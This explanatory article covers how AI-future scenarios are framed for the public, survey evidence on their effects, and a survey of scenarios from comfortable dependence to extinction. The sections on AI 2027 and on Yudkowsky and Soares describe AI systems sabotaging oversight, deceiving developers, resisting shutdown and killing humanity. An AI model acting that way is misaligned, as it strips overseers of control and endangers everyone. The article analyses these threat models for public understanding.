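# Public messages about AI outcomes, from machine-run worlds to human extinction: how they are used and how they affect opinion

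## What scenario framing is and how its effects are measured

Scientists, company heads and campaigners describe very different futures to the public when they talk about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In some, machines make the important decisions and people live well. In others, people gradually lose their influence over the economy and the state, or AI systems that nobody can stop kill everyone. The argument over which of these futures to talk about intensified after the chatbot ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and researchers have since begun to measure how these messages affect people who hear them.

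Scenario framing means presenting AI's future through one particular outcome, so that some features of the issue stand out more than others. A speaker can do this without saying anything false. For example, talking about extinction draws attention to whether anyone can still switch the systems off, while describing a comfortable world run by machines draws attention to who decides and away from death.

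### Changing the words and changing the facts

The standard definition of framing comes from *Framing*, by the political scientist Robert Entman (1993). To frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more prominent in a text, to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, who deserves blame and what to do about it. Entman gave the example of American journalists during the Cold War, who picked out foreign civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, and recommended US support for the other side. Omissions can matter as much as what a text includes. Entman also cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that the frame influenced anyone.

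Researchers distinguish two kinds of frame. An equivalence frame states the same facts in different words. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) gives the example of "two-thirds wins" and "one-third loses". An emphasis frame stresses some facts about an issue over others, such as the moral consequences of homelessness rather than its cost to the emergency services.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran the best-known test of an equivalence frame, which Entman retells. They asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600. Programme A would save 200 people for certain, while programme B offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72% chose A. When the same two programmes were described by how many people would die (400 for certain, or a one-third chance of nobody and a two-thirds chance of all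 600), only 22% chose the certain option.

Scenario framing is almost always a matter of emphasis, and it goes further than most emphasis frames, because a message about extinction and a message about comfortable dependence make different claims about what will happen. Readers who change their minds may therefore have responded to the slant or to an argument they had not heard before. Brugman reports that some scholars want to abandon emphasis frames because their effects cannot be attributed to framing alone. The counterargument is that politicians and journalists rarely confine themselves to equivalent wordings, so experiments with emphasis frames resemble real debate more closely. Equivalent wordings can also convey more than their literal content, since someone who mentions that two-thirds of voters back a policy also hints at backing it. A campaigner who only wants to know how a warning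 affects its audience can mostly ignore this ambiguity, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to conclude that the public is easily led by spin.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of change on the subject of AI in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They edited explanatory articles about language models (the technology behind chatbots) and recommendation systems into two versions with the same substance, which comes close to an equivalence frame. The systems "think" and "make decisions" in one version and "exhibit patterns" in the other. They measured 13 opinions, including opinions on loss of human control and the replacement of workers. Pooling the two technologies, they found evidence of no meaningful difference between the versions on 12 of the opinions, and the result for the thirteenth was unclear.

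Another 97 people read unedited excerpts about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterward, they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less faith in safety testing. Their views on how much responsibility users and developers bear for harm hardly changed, and the result on loss of control was inconclusive.

### Four things a message can change

A message can change a person's risk perception (how likely and how severe they think a danger is), the issue's salience (how high it ranks among the problems they think about or act on), and their willingness to do something about it.

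People can judge a risk's likelihood and its severity very differently. They may think an earthquake in their town is improbable and still expect it to be ruinous, an example from *Impact of risk perception on emergency information seeking behavior*. A question that mixes the two gives answers that are hard to interpret, which is why Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, split an early question about what AI is "capable of causing" into separate questions on likelihood and impact. Even separate questions affect each other. Meier and Song (2025), in *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement*, randomly varied the order of such questions for 1,352 people. Judging probability first pulled people's answers about severity and feeling towards their probability answers, but judging severity or feeling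 first did not have the same effect on their probability answers.

Salience is a separate measure, because a person can worry about an issue and still rank it among the least important. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Yet in a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

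A message's measured effect on willingness to act can depend on which action is measured, as a study of climate messages shows. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short interventions or a passage from a literary text. An intervention meant to induce negative emotions about climate change raised willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%. The largest effects of any intervention on belief in climate change and policy support were 2.3% and 2.6%. Participants could also have real trees planted by completing up to eight pages of a tedious number-screening task. No intervention increased planting relative to the literary passage, and the negative-emotion intervention seemed to reduce it. Fatigue may be part of the explanation, since the interventions that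 lowered planting also took the longest, but some of the negative effects remained after adjusting for time.

The gap between opinion and behaviour also appears in areas other than climate. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour.

### Polls, before-and-after surveys and survey experiments

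A poll asks a sample of people what they think. If the sample is good, the result estimates how many people held a view when the poll was taken, given the question's wording, but it cannot show what made them hold it.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) collects several survey results for that sentence. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with it. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% did. In March 2026, 93% of people waiting to hear a talk on AI and extinction agreed. The samples and dates differ, so the gaps between these figures don't measure the effect of any message. Comparing people who have heard a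 warning with people who have not wouldn't measure it either, because people who are already worried are more likely to go to hear one.

In a before-and-after survey, the same people answer the same questions twice, which avoids comparing different people. Kestin and Soares ran one at the Harvard talk. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then raised counterarguments in a 35-minute moderated conversation, and the audience asked questions afterward. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys with answers that could be matched. The median estimated probability that AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it.

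That jump looks bigger than it is because respondents chose among seven ranges, and the middle respondent crossed from the 40–60% range into the next one. The mean rose by about six points, and 54 of the 89 respondents gave the same answer both times. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the topic, nine gave a higher answer the second time and none gave a lower one. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their answer, and the rest didn't change theirs.

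The talk probably contributed to the shift. But no comparison group spent the hour on something else and answered the same questions, so we can't tell whether the talk had any effect, or how much of the shift came from its arguments, from thinking about the question twice, or from social pressure in a room where the speaker's view was plain. The paper acknowledges this pressure. It also acknowledges that people who choose to attend such an event differ from the public, which limits whom the result applies to.

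In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to read different messages and then compare the groups' answers. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that randomisation allows researchers to interpret the difference between the groups' answers as the effect of the message plus some random noise. Age, politics, earlier worries, exposure to the week's news and the experience of filling in a questionnaire differ between the groups only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large those differences are likely to be. The effect is always relative to what the other group read, so a warning may appear effective when compared with a passage of literature but have no effect when compared with another warning.

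The study by Hou and colleagues contains both designs. Its comparison of the two wordings uses random assignment, while its result for the catastrophic-risk text is a before-and-after change within one group. The second questionnaire used different questions about safety testing from the first, so some of the apparent loss of faith in testing could come from the change in questions. This does not affect the comparison of wordings, because both groups answered the same two sets of questions.

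Researchers often combine the designs to get more precise estimates: they question everyone before and after the message, and also randomise the message. The risk is that answering a question once changes how people answer it the second time. An influential 2021 paper largely dismissed this concern, but *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* notes that the 2021 paper relied on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly practised survey-takers.

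### Reading an effect size

Suppose a researcher randomly splits 2,000 people into two equal groups. One group reads a warning about AI and the other reads nothing. Everyone then rates their worry about losing control of AI from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme).

| Answer | Read nothing | Read the warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 150 | 110 |
| 2 | 200 | 160 |
| 3 | 300 | 290 |
| 4 | 200 | 250 |
| 5 | 150 | 190 |
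| Mean | 3.00 | 3.25 |

The difference is 0.25 points. Researchers judge its size by comparing it with how much people's answers vary within each group. The usual measure of that variation is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of an answer from the average, which is about 1.25 points in both groups. Dividing 0.25 by 1.25 gives 0.2, so the warning moved the average by a fifth of a standard deviation. By a common convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

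The share of people answering 4 or 5 rises from 35% to 44%. It would be fair to report this as a nine-point rise, though that sounds more impressive than "a fifth of a standard deviation". The share answering 5 rises by only four points. The two groups' answers also overlap heavily. If one person is picked at random from each group, there is about a 56% chance that the one who read the warning is more worried, counting ties as half.

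The average also doesn't show how many readers changed their answers or by how much. A difference of 0.25 could come from a quarter of readers each moving up one step, or from one reader in sixteen moving from 1 to 5.

With 1,000 people per group, the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about 0.14 to 0.36, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. With 100 per group and the same averages, the interval would run from about −0.10 to 0.60, and the researcher could not rule out that the warning had no effect.

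### Common weaknesses

Most of these experiments recruit from paid online panels such as Prolific. Panel members typically differ from the general population in age and education, as Hou and colleagues say of their own sample. Randomisation still makes the comparison fair within the panel, but the effect may differ in size among people who never take surveys.

Panel members may also skim. Hou and colleagues dropped anyone who scored below 7 out of 9 on a reading test. This is sensible, but it can bias the comparison because people took the test after reading their assigned text. The test excluded 25 of the 200 people given one version of the language-model articles and 38 of the 200 given the other. If the harder text made a particular kind of reader more likely to fail, the remaining groups were no longer quite random.

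Respondents might guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. Mummolo and Peterson tested this in *Demand effects in survey experiments*, with more than 12,000 participants across five replicated designs. They told some participants the aim of the study, and in one condition offered extra money for answers that fitted the hypothesis, but the results did not change. Gaurav Sood, in *Hey! Participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), suggested that the results held because many participants who were told the aim did not take it in. If so, the finding still eases the worry about obliging respondents, but it raises doubts about whether they read the messages. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects.

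Researchers usually question people minutes after they read a message, before anyone has argued back. A single session can't show whether the effect fades by the next day or builds up over months of similar headlines. When people did see competing frames, in more realistic experiments, Amsalem and Zoizner found only small effects.

Finally, the more outcomes a researcher tests, the more likely a false positive becomes. At the usual threshold, a test has a 5% chance of showing an effect where none exists. If a message affects none of 20 independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false positive is about 64%. Researchers guard against this by preregistering their hypotheses (publishing them before collecting data) and by requiring stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses and report their results with and without this correction for multiple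 tests. Some results pass the threshold only without it.

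## The range of scenarios, from comfortable dependence to extinction

Anyone who describes a future with very advanced AI says or implies who makes the important decisions, whether humans survive, whether they live well, whether people could undo the outcome if they came to dislike it, and how quickly it arrives.

In comfortable dependence, humans live well but machines make the decisions that matter. In extinction scenarios, humans also lose the power to make those decisions, but none of them survive. "Loss of control" is vaguer than either. It means that humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems, whether or not anyone dies.

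### Livestock, pets and children

The idea that machines might keep humans in comfort is older than the computer. In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, who was living in New Zealand and later became a well-known English novelist. He had recently got hold of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life developing far faster than plants or animals. He wrote that man would eventually have "become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man".

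Butler thought people would probably be better off "under the beneficent rule of the machines" than in their present wild state, because people and machines would depend on each other. Machines need people to build, fuel and repair them, so they would look after people as farmers look after sheep. He saw that this protection might last only until machines could reproduce without help. He ended the letter by calling for "war to the death" against every machine, and added that if readers thought this impossible, their servitude had already begun. The letter is partly a joke, but a speaker who quotes only the lines about the horse and the dog makes its warning sound reassuring.

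Butler developed these ideas in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), as noted in a later article in The Press (Papers Past archive). The Erewhonians have destroyed most of their machinery because a scholar persuaded them that machines would come to rule them. The scholar expected this to happen so gradually that people would never be shocked into resisting.

In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), comfortable dependence ends badly without any hostility. People live alone in underground rooms, where the Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation with distant friends. Nobody understands the whole Machine any more. When it breaks down, the people who depend on it die, and only some outcasts on the surface survive.

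The comparison with pets became popular later, and people often repeat it without its context. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a Life magazine feature about an early robot, quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Minsky had just warned that once computers got control, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the computers allowed it, so being kept as pets was the lucky outcome. He answered the suggestion of simply unplugging a dangerous computer by saying that switching off a system that runs a country's economy is like cutting off the country's food supply. The wording comes from Darrach's account of their conversation, which may not be exact, since the article gets some details wrong (it calls Alan Turing "Ronald Turing").

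Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak twice compared people's future under AI to life as a pet in 2015. In a March interview with the Australian Financial Review, he wondered whether people would end up as gods, family pets or ants that get stepped on. By June, he saw being a pet more favorably, and he told a technology conference in Austin that he expected intelligent machines to take good care of people.

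Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, prefers the image of a mother and child. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that the only example we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby", so developers should build something like maternal instincts into AI. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said. *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive* (Egan, CNN) and *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025, Fortune) give the same wording in their reports of the talk. A longer version of the quotation, in Contemporary Quotations' *Hinton and AI*, includes the phrase "we'll be its babies".

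It is hard to tell who is in charge in this picture. The baby controls the mother in the sense that her instincts make its needs count. But according to TechCentral.ie, Hinton has also said that he wants AI mothers rather than AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". People would then lose the power to dismiss the system. At the Las Vegas conference he used a similar relationship to describe the danger that AI systems might one day control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. Hinton gave Egan's audience no method for building such instincts and said it was unclear how to do it technically. In a December interview with Zhao (2025), he said he had held the view for only a few months.

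### Tegmark's twelve outcomes

The physicist Max Tegmark set out a broader range of 12 outcomes in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarised them for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded.

An AI runs the world in several of the scenarios. Under the "benevolent dictator", everybody knows that the AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. The "protector god" steers events to make people happy, but it preserves their feeling of control and hides so well that many doubt it exists. Both are forms of comfortable dependence. Under the "zookeeper", an all-powerful AI keeps some humans alive, but they feel like zoo animals and lament their fate.

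Innovation Vista's summary of the book nevertheless groups the zookeeper with the benevolent dictator as examples of friendly AI coexisting peacefully with humans. That makes sense if survival is the only test, but it leaves out how differently the two AIs treat people, which would matter most to those in the zoo.

Humans die out in three of the 12 outcomes. In "conquerors", an AI gets rid of people because it sees them as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources. In "descendants", AIs also replace humanity but give it a graceful exit, and people come to regard them as worthy children. In "self-destruction", humans kill themselves off by other means before anyone builds a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human). Humans also cause the misery in "1984", another of the 12 outcomes, where a surveillance state run by people, not machines, permanently bans certain AI research.

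Conn's summaries describe where humanity ends up and give little indication of how it got there or how long it took.

### Gradual disempowerment, step by step

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, concentrate on the route. Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, with no sudden takeover. No AI needs to plot against anyone. The argument has six steps:

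1. Economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want today, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems in line partly by deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems need human work and thought to function.
3. If AI supplies the work and thought instead, people lose both kinds of influence, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
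4. Where a system already rewards behaviour that harms people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble spreads. A company can use money to influence policy, and then use the policy to make more money.
6. If all the systems drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

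The argument depends largely on its second step. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people tend to overlook how much being needed protects them, because nobody has lived without that protection. Workers receive around 60% of US economic output as pay, a share that has been stable for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. If AI does the work, people lose the wages they spend, and businesses have less reason to make what people want.

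States have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Oil-rich governments that live on exports instead of taxes need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less. An automated police force would have no officers who might disobey an order to fire on a crowd. Destructive ideologies have always needed living followers, which limited how much harm they could do before they died out. AI systems could keep spreading such ideologies without those followers.

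Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed AI companies and shared out the money, people would have incomes but would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. Relative disempowerment is a comfortable dependence that develops slowly. People may stay rich and see crime fall and public services improve. Elections still take place, but politicians rely on AI advice that citizens cannot follow, and a growing share of the economy serves purposes that have nothing to do with people. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is booming. Kulveit and colleagues compare humans in this position to factory-farmed cattle, which depend for food and shelter on systems they cannot understand or affect. Butler's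 horses and dogs also depended on their masters for food and shelter, so much of how bad the dependence seems comes from the choice of animal.

A gradual loss of control to AI could also end in human extinction. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction through pollution, resource depletion or war.

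Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that this kind of scenario leaves out collective resistance. The scenario's feedback loops all make matters worse, whereas real societies also produce strikes, political movements and bans that counteract them. How people interpret a technology also affects what happens, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. Jedlička therefore expects major social conflict, possibly set off just by people anticipating very advanced AI.

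Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion, that states could use AI to predict and prevent protests, and that countries that held back on AI would lose ground to those that did not. They also think people can still intervene. The disagreement is therefore about the timing and strength of resistance. Jedlička's objection has force if people resist while the economy and the army still need them, but much less if they wait until those institutions can run without them.

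### A takeover in *AI 2027*

In a sudden takeover, AI systems seize control within months or a few years, by deception or by force. The best-known recent example is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. It has two alternative endings, which depend on one decision.

By October 2027, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, relies on an AI called Agent-4 for most of its research. OpenBrain's safety staff find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging work that might expose its real goals, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

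In the "race" ending they vote 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 gains influence by giving excellent advice and lobbying well. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't give it the power to talk anyone into anything, because they expect readers to find that hard to believe. The economy booms and politics becomes friendlier, but after December 2027 humans probably have no realistic chance of deciding their own future.

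Over the next two years Agent-5 manages the economy so well that people are happy to lose their jobs to it. The American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace treaty and a shared successor that secretly serves neither country. By late 2029 most people either go through the motions of their old jobs or live on "an incredibly luxurious universal basic income". In mid-2030, to make room for factories and solar panels, the AI kills them with biological weapons it has quietly spread through major cities.

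Until the end of 2029, the scenario describes comfortable dependence. The people in it have no way to tell whether this will last or end in extinction, and by then they can no longer change the outcome.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, disputes the final step. He argues that a world with such advanced technology would also have far better defences, so a biological attack would be far from certain to succeed. That is a fair objection if the defenders control their own technology, but by 2030 in the race ending, a single AI with no rival runs nearly everything. The objection then depends on whether people would let one system get into that position. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a 2026 variant by the AI Futures Project, starts with three companies only a month apart.

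In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to a design whose reasoning people can read. Researchers use it to build a series of safer systems, and humans stay in control, but only a few of them. The *AI 2027* committee decides how much help its AI may give in the presidential election, and settles on equal access for both major parties. It mostly tries to avoid the question of whether the AI should serve all of humanity, only Americans or the committee's own members. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the two endings as human extinction and an "irreversible concentration of power".

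Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend neither ending. They first wrote the race ending, which they found most plausible, and then added a more hopeful one. In 2026 they published a scenario they do favour, *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree on a slowdown that each can verify, superintelligence arrives only in 2040, and the whole process stays reversible. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo and colleagues want companies in several countries to develop AI slowly and openly instead of racing in secret.

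### Extinction as the expected result

Kokotajlo and colleagues present extinction as one branch of a story. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if any group builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how developers make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals line by line, and this does not ensure that it has the goals they intended. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this training to human evolution. People evolved a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy, and then they invented sweeteners with no calories. A superintelligence might likewise end up pursuing something only loosely connected to its training.

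Almost any such goal would be easier to reach with more energy and raw materials, they continue, and humans use both. Humans might also switch the system off or build a rival. The AI would therefore have reasons to remove them even if it didn't hate them, and it would be capable enough to win. The book includes a fictional account of how this could happen, but its argument does not depend on the details, just as you can predict that a far stronger chess player will beat you without knowing which moves they will make. *AI 2027* also uses chess, but to acknowledge how uncertain its story becomes once AI systems outthink people.

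The argument depends heavily on whether developers would get a second chance. If dangerous goals appeared early, in weaker systems, researchers might learn to correct them, as they do in the slowdown ending. Yudkowsky and Soares think methods that work on weaker systems will probably fail on the first system powerful enough to kill everyone, and that nobody will be left to learn from the mistake. Hinton takes the danger seriously but is much less certain, and puts the chance that AI wipes out humans at 10% to 20%.

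### Decisive and accumulative risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a severe, permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to such a catastrophe. The decisive route is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent AI, as in the scenario Yudkowsky and Soares describe. On the accumulative route, smaller harms build up and weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

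Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with an imagined 2040 in which AI-made falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible and criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Surveillance has spread from authoritarian states to democracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society might cope with any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to handle. She compares this to climate change, where each emission looks minor.

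Speakers in public debates about AI often treat existential risk and immediate harms as separate subjects. In 2023, for instance, Hinton told CNN that his concerns differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, and he did not regard hers as existentially serious. But if immediate harms can accumulate into an existential catastrophe, work on misinformation or surveillance also reduces existential risk.

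Accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment are easy to confuse because both are slow. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts them under one heading, "gradual loss of control". It defines the category by a build-up of disruptions and a critical event, much as Kasirzadeh does, and illustrates it with people losing their jobs to AI until they cannot afford to live. But Kasirzadeh describes a society that becomes fragile and breaks. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, institutions may work better than ever but stop serving people, so someone watching for a breakdown could miss disempowerment.

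### The scenarios compared

The table applies the five questions to the main scenarios. "Open" means that the scenario's description does not settle the answer.

| Scenario | Who decides? | Do humans survive? | Do they live well? | Can people reverse it? | How fast? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Butler's letter | Machines | Yes | Yes, like well-kept animals | Only by acting early | Over ages |
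| "The Machine Stops" | A machine nobody fully understands | Only a few | In comfort, until the breakdown | No | Slow decline, sudden end |
| Hinton's mother and child | A caring AI, perhaps guided by human needs | Yes | Yes | Open, but "you can't fire your mother" | Open |
| Benevolent dictator | AI | Yes | Most people think so | Open | Open |
| Zookeeper | AI | Some | No | Open | Open |
| Descendants | AI | No | Yes, until the end | No | Open |
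| Relative disempowerment | Humans in name, AI in practice | Yes | Possibly very well | Effectively no | Gradual |
| Absolute disempowerment | AI-run institutions | In doubt | No | Effectively no | Gradual |
| Accumulative collapse | Nobody in particular | In doubt | No | No | Slow build-up, sudden end |
| *AI 2027*, race | AI, from about the end of 2027 | No | Yes, until mid-2030 | Not after 2027 | Under three years |
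| *AI 2027*, slowdown | A small committee advised by AI | Yes | Probably | Probably not | A few years |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Superintelligent AI | No | No | No | Open |

Humans lose the important decisions in nearly every row of the table, but the scenarios differ widely on whether people survive and live well. Someone who hears only that AI will "take over" therefore learns little about whether people would survive or what their lives would be like.

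### Why "extinction or severe disempowerment" is hard to interpret

Researchers and campaigners often ask about extinction and permanent disempowerment together, as the survey at the Harvard talk did. The philosophical reason for grouping them is that, if humanity's long-run potential matters most, both outcomes are alike in ending it for good. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers both extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable future development. The philosopher Toby Ord similarly groups extinction with an unrecoverable loss of humanity's potential.

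Many people care more about whether they and their children will be alive and happy. For them, a painless life under machine rule is very different from death by a biological weapon.

Combining the two also makes answers hard to interpret. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 9% chance of extinction and a 1% chance that machines rule permanently over comfortable humans, while Ben thinks the chances are 1% and 9%. Both answer 10% when a survey asks about "extinction or severe disempowerment", although Ana thinks extinction is nine times as likely as Ben does. Carla agrees with Ben on both probabilities, but she would be happy to live under a benevolent machine, so she doesn't count that as severe disempowerment and answers 1%.

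A speaker who warns of an "existential catastrophe" may mean relative disempowerment, while the audience imagines mass death. Statements about extinction alone, such as the 2023 statement, avoid this ambiguity but leave out every scenario in which people survive but lose power.

### Is comfortable dependence a good outcome?

Some people would welcome rule by machines. Humans already rely on institutions they cannot understand or control, and most never make a decision that affects the world. If a machine ended war, poverty and disease, people might think it worth giving up their tiny share of political power. In Tegmark's benevolent dictator scenario, most people approve of the AI that rules them. Some AI researchers have gone further and not treated human survival as essential. Ross Quillian, a researcher on computer memory, told Darrach in 1970 that if humans and machines came into conflict,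 "My loyalties go to intelligent life", in whatever medium it arose.

Others call comfortable dependence a catastrophe, even though nobody dies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity would have lost an enormous amount even if living standards never fell, because people could no longer direct resources to ends they had chosen. Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher, told Egan that Hinton's mother-and-child picture was the wrong framing. She wants AI that preserves human agency, and said that nobody should be asked to give up their dignity.

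Part of this dispute is about values. Some people want power only because it protects their welfare, so they would not miss it if something else protected them equally well. Others think that governing themselves is part of a good life and that no amount of comfort would make up for losing it.

There is also a factual dispute about how long the comfort would last. Butler's machines treat people well because they need them, so his reassurance fails once that need ends. Hinton hopes that built-in care could replace need, since a caring AI would not want to lose its maternal instincts. If that works, comfortable dependence might be stable. Otherwise, people would be relying on the goodwill of a system they could not remove, as everyone is by 2029 in the race ending.

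Hinton and Li also compare the outcome with different alternatives. Hinton calls it "the only good outcome" because he doubts that people can keep control of something much smarter than they are, so he sees a choice between AI that acts as a parent to people and AI that replaces them. Li assumes in her objection that people can still choose to remain in charge.

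## Who uses which scenario, and for what purpose

People describe frightening futures involving AI to warn others, to win support for a rule or a pause, or to advertise a product's power. Others bring up the same futures to reassure people who have heard a warning or to discredit whoever gave it. A single sentence can serve several of these purposes, and speakers don't always say which they intend, so listeners have to judge from what the speaker asks for and stands to gain.

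### An example of each purpose

In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma resigned from the safeguards team at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, warning that "the world is in peril". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counts his resignation among at least five notable exits or mass statements over safety at leading AI companies since 2023.

In "Pacing the Frontier", a statement of July 2026, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). They cited danger in support of the request, saying they wanted to "buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted in Semafor).

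Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, tried to reassure policymakers the same month. According to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), he told them not to let "science fiction" fears drive policy, because overreaction could slow AI adoption and weaken America's competitive position. AI companies are Nvidia's main customers, so he has a commercial interest in what policymakers decide.

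In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, attacked the people warning about AI, blaming public distrust of it on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" ("doomer" is a mocking word for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe). According to Roytburg (2025), he was alleging a $1 billion plot by effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The warnings could be accurate even if he were right about who pays for them.

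Open use of extinction to promote a product is harder to find, because nobody has a reason to admit to it. The evidence comes from critics' readings of other people's warnings. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, points to a line that the researcher Jacob Coxon wrote when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026: "Do not underestimate the power of this technology." Serazio thinks the warning works as marketing, even though Coxon insisted in the same posts that it was "not a marketing stunt".

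### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The public campaign began on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute gave a long list of dangers and asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then the newest model from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

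The letter gave its reasons as four questions: whether to let machines flood the news with propaganda, whether to automate every job, whether to build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. It did not use the word "extinction". People who cared only about propaganda could sign alongside people who feared for the species, and the letter eventually collected more than 31,000 signatures. It ended on a hopeful scenario, a long "AI summer" in which society enjoys the systems it already has.

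Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a nearly opposite statement, which named one danger and made no specific demand. Its signatories agreed that lowering the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority worldwide, alongside other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that the 22-word statement had more than 350 signatories. Few people at the leading laboratories had signed the pause letter, but the heads of three of them signed this statement: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton also signed. The organisers noted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that Meta's leaders had not.

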